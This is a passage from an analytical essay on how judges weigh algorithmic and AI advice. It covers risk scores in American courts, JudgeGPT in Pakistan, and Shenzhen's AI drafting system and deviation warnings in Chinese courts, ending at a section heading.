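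The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. Unlike a throw of the dice, the AI's prediction depends on the image. An expert's second estimate does too, so the two can be correlated even if the expert ignores the AI. Suppose the experts made fresh estimates in the second round, with errors independent of their first ones and of the AI's. If the images differed widely and the experts and the AI were equally accurate, the regression would still give the AI a weight of about 0.5. If experts misread the same image in the same way twice, this false weight would be smaller, but not necessarily zero. The drop in average error suggests that the AI did influence the experts, but measuring how much would require a group that estimated twice without it.

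Time pressure seemed to increase reliance on the AI, whose regression weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. But the countdown also made the experts' first estimates less accurate, which would by itself raise the AI's weight. In the 19 negative consultations under each condition, the resulting estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but chance could easily produce such a gap with so few cases.

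The researchers also calculated a reliance score for individual estimates, and found lower scores among people with more experience. The score does not reflect the direction of a change, so an expert who goes from 30 to 20 per cent after the AI suggests 50 receives a score of 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. Lower reliance was not always an advantage, since the AI was often right.

### Why people discount the machine

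The opposite error is to give a machine's advice less weight than it deserves. People were long thought to show algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for a reluctance to rely on algorithms that outperform people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) challenged that view with six experiments, in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the average weight of advice in that work was about 0.45, compared with a typical weight of about 0.3.

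People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a human adviser's and still give it too little weight. A weight of 0.45 is slightly too low if the algorithm is as accurate as the person receiving the advice, and much too low if it is considerably more accurate.

In laboratory studies of predicting reoffending, people mostly underused algorithms' advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment from the same year, advice made people more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone.

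An average weight can also hide the fact that people follow advice in some cases and disregard it in others. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call it selective adherence when people follow advice that fits a stereotype about the person concerned. An official who gave an algorithm a weight of 0.5 when it rated a member of one group dangerous, and 0.1 when it gave a member of another group the same rating, would have an unremarkable average of 0.3. A researcher has to compare responses to the same advice about different people to detect this, which court records sometimes allow.

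### Virginia's judges and the young

American courts have used risk scores for decades, mostly simple sums of points for factors such as age and past convictions. The scores predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They differ from the sentences a Chinese system suggests, but American studies of risk scores are the best record of how judges treat a formula's advice in real cases.

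In the early 2000s Virginia introduced a score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Those who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion, a sentence other than jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. These defendants were almost identical, so a sudden difference in their sentences would show the effect of the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

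The recommendation to divert defendants from custody clearly influenced judges, but they followed it in fewer than half of cases. In other cases judges were more lenient than the system, especially toward young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but judges have traditionally seen it as a reason for leniency. The likelihood of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

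Stevenson and Doleac argue that the judges were lenient because they considered young people less blameworthy, and so were pursuing a different aim from the score's. A researcher who treated the score as the right answer would record this leniency as a mistake. In *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, Donohue (2019) feared that a precise risk forecast would anchor judges on keeping dangerous people off the streets, at the expense of the other purposes of punishment. Virginia's judges evidently kept at least one other consideration in mind.

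Their departures were less defensible on race, because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. This resembles selective adherence, although the records do not show whether the judges were responding to differences the score left out. Racial disparities did not increase statewide, but they did increase in the courts that responded most to the score.

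Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again found no detectable gain in public safety.

### A recommendation as cover

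Judges may follow a recommendation without believing it, because it protects them if something goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this with bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges there could already see whether the state's score rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, scores of 0 to 5 counted as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. From June 2011, a new policy also recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants.

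The calculation of the score stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants still rose by about 50 per cent compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, which should not have happened if judges cared only about predictions.

Some of that increase could have come from judges who had never looked at the risk level before, since the policy also required them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced a minor charge and had no risk factors, even though any judge could see without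 a score that they were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone on the system's recommendation and that person commits a crime, whoever designed the system shares the blame. Evidence from Virginia offers some support for this. After courts there adopted a risk score for sex offenders, sentences fell overall, even though lawmakers had intended the score only to permit longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have shielded lenient judges from political attack, though they are unsure of the explanation.

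The Kentucky result does not establish that liability was the reason. Judges also learn from a recommendation what the state wants, and some may have followed it out of respect for the policy. Either way, Albright's evidence counts against both anchoring and misplaced trust in the algorithm as full explanations, because the score was the same before and after June 2011. Judges can follow a machine more closely just because the consequences of ignoring it have changed. That possibility is at least as relevant in Chinese courts, where superiors supervise judges closely.

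### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

Whether an override is a good decision depends on whether the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they often overrode it, detaining people with low risk scores and releasing people with high ones.

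A judge who detains nearly everyone will see few new crimes regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 100 of 125 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court or commit a new offence. If only 16 of the 100 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's failure rate is two percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. The court assigned cases almost at random, which made the comparison reasonable.

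By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges, so this group was only a handful of people.

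The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The less successful judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

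*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. The trial included 1,891 cases. A judge making initial release decisions received a score and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, and decided the rest without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results and found that the recommendations had not made decisions about cash bail any more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the score or a large language model of the time would have made them less accurate.

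The two studies tested different aspects of an algorithm's performance. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the court received them, and found that these called for cash bail too often. An algorithm can rank defendants roughly correctly and still set the wrong cutoff for recommending cash bail. A judge would then do well to trust its ranking but reject many of its recommendations, and an override rate would not show that the judge was doing both.

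Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of the trial cases where the judge saw the score. This figure includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision without seeing it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial, the frequent overrides and the declining use in Virginia that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. The average effects are indeed modest, but accuracy can stay the same because harmful and helpful changes cancel out. If the judges in the invented theft example had corrected only 12 mistakes instead of 30, their accuracy would have stayed at 75 per cent even though they still abandoned 40 per cent of the right answers that the program contradicted. The American studies mostly report average effects and overrides, neither of which can rule out automation bias in the cases where the machine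 was wrong.

Nearly all of this research also concerns scores simple enough to add up by hand. A judge may find it easier to disagree with a score of 14 points than with a fluent paragraph of legal reasoning.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest study of judges using a language model took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave trial judges JudgeGPT, an assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches almost 130,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model and cites them in footnotes so that the judge can check the answer.

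The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, including warnings about invented citations. A second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a third group of 182 took only the general course. Access alone had a limited effect on use. Judges who received JudgeGPT and the general course submitted about 25 more prompts than the group without access, while those who received the specific training submitted about 212 more.

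Districts where more judges had the tool and the training resolved more cases. The estimated gain was 6.3 per cent, or 1,848 cases a year, in a district with the median share of such judges. Appeals per case did not rise. A language model also rated judgments written after the training slightly better than the same judges' earlier ones. Its ratings agreed with those of Pakistani lawyers about 71 per cent of the time.

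The gain in cases is surprisingly large. In the median district, only about one judge in five had the tool and the training. If these judges handled a fifth of the cases and their colleagues did not speed up, a 6.3 per cent gain for the district would require each of them to resolve about 32 per cent more cases (6.3 / 0.2). The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month, so each trained judge would have resolved about 36 more a month with a tool they opened once or twice a week. The researchers found no sign that the benefits spread to colleagues without access. Assignment was random among judges, but the case figures exist only for whole districts and for a single year after the rollout, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

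The stable appeal rate is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about automation bias. A party can appeal against a mistake only after noticing it, and higher courts had not yet had time to reverse the new judgments. The trial compared judges with and without the assistant but did not test how they responded when it gave them a wrong answer, so it has no figure comparable to the pathologists' 38 negative consultations.

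The chat logs show where such errors might arise. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, they handed over part of the decision, asking the model to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. Training made judges more likely to decide the outcome before asking for help with the text.

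Counting negative consultations would miss many errors in that last fifth of prompts. The count includes only people who had the right answer and gave it up, but a judge who asks the model for the outcome at the start may never have formed a view. To measure this reliance, a researcher would have to give some judges a wrong draft and others no draft, then compare how many in each group reached the wrong result.

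## What Chinese judges report about following and overriding the systems

The chat logs from Pakistan recorded what judges asked a machine to do, but outsiders know about Chinese judges' habits mostly from interviews, court journals and official publicity. These accounts show why a judge might ignore a recommended case or a drafted paragraph, but not how often that happens. None of the studies described here counted how many of the recommended cases judges open.

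By the end of 2021, 3,256 Chinese courts had software that automatically recommended similar cases to judges, according to figures in Fan Chuanming's *被敞视的法官* (2024).

### Poor matches and short hours

Susan Finder, who writes the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, asked some highly experienced judges in major cities about the People's Court Case Database roughly ten months after it opened in February 2024. Finder calls the sample unscientific. All the judges said they would consult the database, because they have to and because it helps with similar cases. Several complained that it held too few cases in any one area of law for a proper comparison. One said the summaries were too abstract and left out too many facts. The summaries also omit the parties' names and the case number, so this judge had trouble tracing the original judgments.

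In the 8,000-yuan theft, the judge can't tell whether the earlier case fits if its summary leaves out whether the earlier thief had a record. A careful judge would then give the case little weight, while a hurried one might assume it fits because the Supreme People's Court approved it. Finder does not report which of these the judges do.

The national judgments website held more than 38 million judgments by January 2018, according to Gu Peidong's *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应* (2018). Gu, a law professor, considers this an advantage because it makes a close match more likely, but a judge also has more results to sort through.

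Some court insiders are critical of push software too. *从经验理性到数字理性* (Xiao, Ji and Niu, 2024), written by one member of the leadership and two members of the trial divisions of a Shanghai district court, lists problems with the data, the processing of case information, the algorithms and the way judges cite the results. Its proposed remedies include better source data, a search model built on the elements of each case, and deviation warnings. The warnings would pressure judges who ignore the recommended cases, which is hard to justify until the matching improves.

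Judges may also lack the time to compare cases. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) interviewed at length 51 trial and enforcement judges in north, central and south-east China, chosen deliberately rather than at random. The judges described heavy workloads, demanding performance targets and too few staff. They coped by working faster and for longer hours, and came to organise their work around closing cases. The researchers think this could harm the quality of decisions.

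That study was about workload in general and did not test recommendation software. But a judge who needs to close a case could skip a list of recommended cases or adopt the first one that looks close enough, so time pressure could make judges use the software less often and also less critically. The people who choose the software may feel this pressure less. In a questionnaire for Hu Changming's *人力资源组织因素对中国法官离职影响的实证考察* (2026), ordinary judges reported more pressure at work than judges in leadership posts.

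### When judges go looking for earlier cases

Judges seem most willing to use earlier cases when the statutes give no clear answer. Gu argues that finding a similar decision is much easier than working out how a mass of legislation applies to complicated facts, so earlier cases are especially useful in difficult or novel disputes. A judge who wants to depart from a comparable decision then needs more persuasive reasons than the earlier court gave.

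This is a scholar's analysis, but it fits what Yuan Ye saw as an intern at one of the Supreme People's Court's circuit courts in 2018. One judge, whose case raised a question no Chinese court had decided, asked all the interns to search for American cases.

Yuan Ye also describes a carefully reasoned departure from an earlier decision. In a complicated retrial, a judge's assistant found a decision by another circuit court that contradicted the assistant's proposal, although court rules did not yet require a search. The assistant cited it in the internal report, alongside high court decisions that supported the proposal, and answered its reasoning point by point. This much work may be possible in the country's highest court, but a district judge with several hundred cases a year could seldom do it.

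### Shenzhen: the judge decides and a model drafts the reasons

The most detailed independent research on Chinese judges and language models comes from Shenzhen, where the courts launched an AI assistance system on 28 June 2024. John Zhuang Liu, a researcher on the Zhejiang precedent experiment, visited about 20 local judges and technical developers between July and November that year. He has stayed in close contact with them since, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview in the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

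Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a typical pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment.

If judges always worked this way, the software could hardly anchor their initial decisions. But it does more than draft. Before the initial decision, it can also summarise the facts from the parties' statements and evidence, identify the points in dispute, and suggest questions for the judge to ask at the hearing. If the summary in a theft case left out the repayment and the judge decided on a longer sentence as a result, the model would then write reasons for a decision that its own summary had influenced.

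Many of the judges resisted the system at first because learning a new way of working takes effort. Most changed their minds after trying it and began using it often. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases told Liu that a person could write down every fact and still overlook some details, but the AI would not forget them.

Other judges continued to ignore the system. Those who specialise in small-loan claims had little interest in it, because such cases seldom need complicated reasoning. Some thought it was of limited use in extremely complicated cases, and one found it impractical for both very simple and very complicated ones. Some company-law judges disagreed, because they had used it to draft reasons in many complicated cases.

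These judges mostly described whether the system saved them work. Liu told 第一财经 that many users had found it hardly ever invented statutes, but gave no example of a judge who had caught a wrong suggestion and overridden it. The group was also small and included developers. The court had assigned 11 judges to the project full-time to make sure the system suited judges' daily needs, and if Liu interviewed any of them, they were describing a tool they had helped design.

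Liu and Li's main worry is that the three steps may strengthen a judge's existing errors. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that the argument doesn't work. They lose this check if a model can produce an orderly argument for whatever result they enter. Liu says in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is easy to direct a model to write anything, which might reduce self-reflection.

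This differs from automation bias because the judge starts with a mistaken view and the machine's output conforms to it. The two could combine if an incomplete summary led the judge to the wrong decision and well-written reasons then made that decision harder to abandon. Liu and Li tested their idea in an experiment with real judges and call the results mixed. In June 2026 Liu still described the idea to 第一财经 as more a researcher's concern than an established finding.

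Liu and Li expect the three-step pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because the judge is responsible for the judgment. But the rules that make judges responsible do not require them to form a view before consulting the machine. In 2026 the Shenzhen courts added an agent that answers judges' questions by planning its own steps and drawing on the case file. A judge could ask it about the central dispute before deciding anything, as some of the Pakistani judges did with JudgeGPT.

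Liu expects the pattern to last at least ten years partly because AI cannot yet judge facts from complicated evidence, but that limit may not last so long. According to 第一财经, some people inside the courts already worry that software that drafts judgments or guides their content goes beyond assistance and affects judges' independence.

### More cases for each judge

The courts' own publicity is more enthusiastic. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, published in the system's first year, senior Shenzhen judge Fu Luqi calls the assistant highly impressive. In one complicated case it flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which prompted further questions at the hearing. This example of software helping a judge check the facts is believable and fits what the company-law judge told Liu, but a court has little reason to publicise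 judges who found its system useless.

In the two years to September 2026, the system assisted with more than 600,000 cases in Shenzhen, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a report of an official visit to the court. The Supreme People's Court had built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing them before a gradual national launch.

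The word "assisted" could cover anything from reading a summary to adopting a whole draft. Shenzhen's courts handle over 700,000 cases a year, so 600,000 in two years would be less than half of them. Yet Newsgd reported that judges had used the system in 95 per cent of civil, commercial and administrative cases within months of its launch. Criminal and enforcement cases may explain part of the difference, or the two figures may count different things.

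Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average, according to the court's own figures in Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. Whether judges with this caseload have time to check the software's output depends on how much time it saves them.

If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the time available for each case fell from roughly 4.0 hours (2,000 / 495) to 2.7 hours (2,000 / 744), a loss of about 81 minutes. The court claims in its publicity that the system cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. If each case requires one such document, that saves about 55 minutes. The time left for everything else, including reading the file and checking the draft, would then have fallen by about 26 minutes, from 3.0 hours to 2.6.

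The real loss could be smaller if the software also speeds up reading, if assistants do more of the work, or if the additional cases were simple. It could be larger because judges did not have to check someone else's reasons when they wrote their own. On these figures, the courts appear to have used the time saved to handle more cases instead of checking more carefully.

The software's share of the increase is unclear. In the first three months after the launch, civil and commercial judges each closed on average 48.5 per cent more cases a month than a year earlier, but the total number of such cases closed rose by only 31 per cent. If both figures cover the same cases, about 12 per cent fewer judges were sharing the work (1.31 / 1.485 = 0.88). Such a large increase so soon after the launch, while some judges were still resisting the system, suggests that something else was also pushing judges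 to work faster.

### What a deviation warning sets off

A judge who has no time to check a recommendation may also have reasons not to challenge it. Fan, a legal scholar in Shanghai, explains these reasons using court reform documents and descriptions of the software.

Supervisors used to monitor judges mainly through documents, such as a request for approval before the decision or the judgment itself afterwards. Now they share a digital platform with judges, and can see which stage a case has reached, what the judge did there and how far it departs from a preset standard. The judge can't tell whether anyone is watching. Fan compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so learn to control themselves.

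A judge who keeps to the standards may receive no warning from the supervision system. In Taizhou, a city in Zhejiang, the intermediate court's system has 60 risk indicators and gives red, yellow or blue warnings. A deviation warning also lets the court president or division head step in, so a judge who departs from past practice may have to deal with a superior.

The superior's opinion matters because courts keep performance files on their judges. The results affect promotion, bonuses, awards and even whether someone remains a judge. Fan quotes a book on Shanghai's digital courts in which guides to handling similar cases are the standard for identifying wrongly decided ones. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) reports that courts also assess judges on how often higher courts amend or reverse their decisions, which gives judges a strong incentive to follow precedents. Since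 2024 the Supreme People's Court has also wanted performance evaluations to cover judges' use of cases from its database, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor.

Fan concludes that self-interested judges do best by limiting their own discretion and satisfying the formal standards, which saves time, reduces their risk of liability and lets them close more cases. This is a persuasive account of judges' incentives, but Fan did not measure how many judges act on them. Professional pride or a sense of fairness could outweigh these incentives.

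### Must judges justify rejecting the machine?

According to a widely repeated claim, Chinese judges must explain themselves in writing whenever they reject a machine's recommendation. The claim goes back to a July 2022 South China Morning Post story, Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, about a report on the courts' technology. Citing the newspaper, the technology news site The Decoder wrote that judges are supposed to consult an AI system before passing sentence and must issue a written statement if they reject its advice. An article in the Hong Kong edition of China Daily stated more cautiously that a judge "is expected, for the record, to provide reasons". It added that some judges may accept a recommendation they doubt because they are reluctant to challenge the system.

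The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinions on AI do not require judges to explain in writing why they disagree with a system's result. Under the opinions, AI may not replace a judge's decision however far the technology advances, and its results may serve only as a reference. Users may choose whether to accept AI assistance and may stop using it at any time. It would be odd to require written reasons from judges who consult AI and disagree with it when they are free not to use it at all.

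The court's 2020 opinions on similar-case search contain only narrower duties, though they came five months after the newspaper story and might have replaced an earlier requirement. Under the opinions, a judge who has to search for similar cases must put the results on record and explain whether the decision follows them. If a party relies on a Guiding Case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. These duties concern earlier cases, not a machine's advice, and apply whether the judge follows the case or departs from it. In practice, though, a judge needs an argument to justify a departure but can usually explain agreement in a sentence.

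The claim may also have grown out of deviation warnings. CGTN (2022), a state broadcaster, reported in December 2022 that judges warned about an inconsistent judgment would have to give additional explanations for the difference. The Supreme People's Court's opinions are compatible with such a requirement, because they allow courts to use AI results as a reference for both deciding and supervising trials. An earlier policy of the court, quoted by Fan, calls for intelligent warnings when the process or result of a trial deviates from the norm.

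In the story, several limited duties therefore seem to have become a general one. Judges may well have to justify a draft that sets off a warning, depending on the local software and their superior, but the court's national opinions don't require them to justify closing a recommended case without using it. Judges who are unsure of the rules might still behave as if the general duty existed.

### Following without agreeing

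The judge's choice can be set out as a comparison. Suppose that a judge disagrees with a displayed sentence. Departing from it is worthwhile for the judge if

B > E + R + L,

where B is the value the judge places on a better-fitting outcome, E is the effort of explaining the departure, R is the expected cost of review by colleagues or superiors, and L is the additional risk of blame. All four can be measured in hours of the judge's time.

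In the theft case, suppose the software recommends eight months and the judge thinks six would be right. The judge is willing to spend 5 hours to get the sentence right, so B is 5. Writing an explanation takes 1 hour. There is a 50 per cent chance of a 3-hour discussion with superiors, so R is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Being blamed for a bad decision would be as unpleasant as 200 hours of extra work. The chance of blame is 2 per cent after departing from the recommendation and 0.5 per cent after following it, so L is (0.02 − 0.005) × 200 = 3.

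The burdens add up to 5.5 hours, so the judge gives eight months. If the court accepted a brief note that took ten minutes, the total would fall to about 4.7 hours and the judge would give six months. The judge believes throughout that six months is right, so this is deference rather than anchoring.

Judges can be blamed for following a recommendation as well as for overriding it. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, told reporters that judicial responsibility rests with the human judge, according to Newsgd. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, judges are responsible for life for the quality of the cases they decide. A judge who adopts a bad suggestion cannot officially pass the responsibility to the software, so judges have good reason to check its suggestions.

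However, an unusual sentence can trigger a warning as soon as the judge drafts it, while a wrong sentence that matches the recommendation triggers none and may come to light only if someone appeals or reviews the file. As in Kentucky, a recommendation may also make blame easier to avoid in practice, because responsibility is shared. Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork on Shanghai's system that its complexity offered an excuse when a sentence was wrong, since the fault could lie with the algorithm, its developer, the prosecutor or the judge.

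Strategic compliance should also produce a different pattern of sentences from anchoring. If a judge would have given 18 months and the system's range is seven to ten, anchoring might bring the sentence down to 14. A judge who only wants to avoid the warning would choose 10, because 14 is still outside the range. An unusual number of sentences just inside the limit would suggest that judges are avoiding the warning. Strategic judges should also give in on small disagreements and insist on large ones, because a small correction matters less to them but may take almost as much explaining.

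In Wu and Lin's data, judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 per cent of the others. These rates alone don't show why. Judges may have deferred to the system, or prosecutors may simply have used it to predict judges' sentences more accurately.

### What judges cannot tell an interviewer

Judges know when they have followed the system to avoid a meeting with a superior, although admitting this to a researcher, and especially to a court press officer, takes some candour. But they can't report an influence they didn't notice. Most of the lawyers in the dice experiment said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it still influenced their sentences.

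Judges' statements about earlier cases may be unreliable for the same reason. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports that most Chinese judges told previous researchers that earlier cases played only a marginal role in their decisions, while some judges rely heavily on the cases they retrieve. The two groups may have different habits, but some of the judges who called earlier cases marginal may have relied on them without realising it, or been reluctant to admit it when court rules discouraged the practice.

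Asking judges about overrides has a similar weakness, because a judge can reject a recommended sentence and still move towards it. Suppose a judge who would have given six months sees a recommendation of 12 and settles on nine. The judge will probably remember only rejecting the recommendation, and an interviewer would record an independent decision.

Wu and Lin report that Shanghai prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the system's recommended sentence once they had seen it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. This is direct evidence that anchoring can be strong enough for users to notice, but it comes from prosecutors rather than judges, and interviews cannot show how many months the recommendation added or removed. Computer records would be better evidence of whether a judge entered an initial sentence before or after opening the recommendation.

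## Whether similar outcomes show reasoned consistency

When judges see the same figure on a display, their sentences become more similar even if the figure was chosen by rolling dice, so a smaller spread does not prove that a court's software works. Sentences may become more similar because judges apply the same relevant reasons to like cases (reasoned consistency), or because they all move towards the same displayed case or number whether or not it fits (convergence on the display).

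### When closer sentences are worse sentences

Suppose three judges would sentence the same defendant to 24, 30 and 42 months, and the right sentence is 30 months. The court installs software that shows all three the same recommended sentence, and each judge gives it half weight, as in the weighting model for anchoring.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Range | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
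| No display | 24 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Display of 48 months | 36 | 39 | 45 | 9 | 114 |
| Display of 30 months | 27 | 30 | 36 | 9 | 15 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances from the right sentence. Without a display, it is (6² + 0² + 12²) / 3 = 60. Both displays halve the range, but one makes the error much smaller and the other nearly doubles it. After seeing 48 months, all three judges are too severe, including Judge B, who would have been exactly right without the display.

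Mean squared error is the variance of the sentences plus the square of their bias, which is the distance between the average sentence and the right one. Without a display, the average is 32 months, the variance is 56 and the bias is 2 months, so the mean squared error is 56 + 2² = 60. When each judge gives half weight to a shared figure, the variance falls to a quarter, or 14, whatever the figure is, but the bias depends on the figure. A display of 48 months gives a bias of 10 months and an error of 14 + 10² = 114. A display of 30 months gives a bias of 1 month and an error of 14 + 1² = 15.

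The same arithmetic also supports displays. In this example, displaying any figure between about 14 and 42 months would reduce the mean squared error, because the judges disagree so much that even a poor common reference point helps.

But mean squared error counts a month too many in prison the same as a month too few. If the display showed 41 months, the error would fall slightly, from 60 to 56, but the average sentence would rise from 32 months to 36.5. People who think it worse to punish too much than too little would not call that an improvement. The errors would also be harder to notice. A defendant who gets 42 months can point to others who got 24 or 30 for the same crime, but not if everyone's sentence is too long.

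Wang draws on the philosopher Jesper Ryberg to make the same point about software that predicts sentences, arguing that a narrow distribution of sentences can lie further from the ideal sentence than a wide one. After the 2011 disorder in Britain, courts gave unusually harsh sentences to deter others, and the appeal court approved. A program trained on those sentences would apply an emergency policy to ordinary cases.

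Past practice can also contain less obvious errors. Wang gives the example of a theft of 8,000 yuan, for which the Chinese guidelines use the first 3,000 yuan to set the starting point of the sentence and the other 5,000 to adjust it. Each of the first 3,000 yuan then adds more to the sentence than each of the rest, and Wang sees no good reason for the difference. If Wang is right, judges who follow the method faithfully will reach similar sentences that all contain the same error.

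### Consistent principles or consistent numbers

The outcome of *Hili v The Queen* (2010), a tax fraud appeal in the High Court of Australia, depended partly on what courts mean by consistency. Two friends had each evaded between $360,000 and $400,000 in tax through false expense claims and sham foreign loans. The first judge sentenced both men to 18 months, with release after seven. A state appeal court doubled the sentences to three years, with release after 18 months. It also described a "norm" under which such offenders serve 60 to 66 per cent of the full sentence in custody, although it set 50 per cent for these two because of special circumstances.

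Six of the High Court's seven judges rejected the norm in a joint judgment. They found it unclear whether "norm" described what courts had done or prescribed what they ought to do. The statute gave no basis for prescribing a norm, and if the word was a description, it was unclear which cases it summarised and why they were comparable. The judges also objected to starting from an assumed figure and then looking for special circumstances to justify departing from it. A judge who reads a program's recommended sentence before the case file starts in much the same way.

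In Hili v The Queen (2010), the High Court of Australia sought consistency in "the application of the relevant legal principles, not some numerical or mathematical equivalence". The court said tables and graphs of past sentences were not useful to a sentencing judge, because the length of a sentence does not explain why a court chose it. Judges can use a range of past sentences as a yardstick, but the fact that courts have sentenced within that range doesn't establish that its ends are the correct limits.

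The judges nevertheless compared cases themselves, and the longer sentences stood. They relied partly on two similar frauds, one of about $318,000 that led to two and a half years in prison and one of just under $329,000 that led to six. They concluded from the gap that the first judge must have misapplied a principle. They knew a good deal about both cases, including that one offender had acted from need and had already suffered two years of public disgrace. On this reasoning, an unusual number is a sign of a possible mistake, which someone still has to look for. A deviation warning could reasonably serve the same purpose if it sent the judge back to the facts. But as Wang observes, such warnings compare only final sentences, so they show the judge that there is a gap but not what caused it.

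The seventh judge, Dyson Heydon, argued separately that two courts could apply the same principle and arrive at different sentences without either being wrong. In the example of the three judges, suppose that anything from 27 to 33 months is acceptable. One of the three sentences is then acceptable when no figure is displayed, two are acceptable when 30 months is displayed, and none is acceptable when 48 months is displayed. A court that takes Heydon's view would count the sentences outside the acceptable range and would not worry about variation within it.

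According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Special Bulletin 9* (2015), the High Court later restated these propositions in *R v Pham*. The leading judgment added that preferring one state's sentencing practices over those of the rest of the country tends to increase inconsistency. Local software could have this effect in any country. If two courts have judges like the three above, and the software displays 30 months in one court and 48 in the other, the range of sentences within each court halves. But the courts' average sentences, which used to be identical, are now nine months apart.

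One of the High Court's reasons is weaker in China. Australia sentences few people for federal crimes, and their cases differ so much that statistics about them mean little, whereas a Chinese city may have thousands of fairly similar thefts. The other reason, that a number alone doesn't show why a judge chose it, applies equally in both countries.

Chinese scholars have raised similar objections to treating uniformity as the goal. Sun Haibo (2024), in *司法类案运用的困境及突破*, argues that a judge may rely on an earlier case only after establishing that it is similar in substance, and must read its rule together with its facts and reasons. Sun supports treating like cases alike but warns against taking the principle to a rigid extreme, because some diversity in judgments is legitimate. Wang likewise distinguishes consistent methods from uniform results. Cai collects Chinese scholars' complaints that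 the sentencing guidelines have already made sentencing rigid, with some judges unwilling to depart from the text even when they can see that it leads to an unreasonable sentence.

### Beijing's judges and their collective experience

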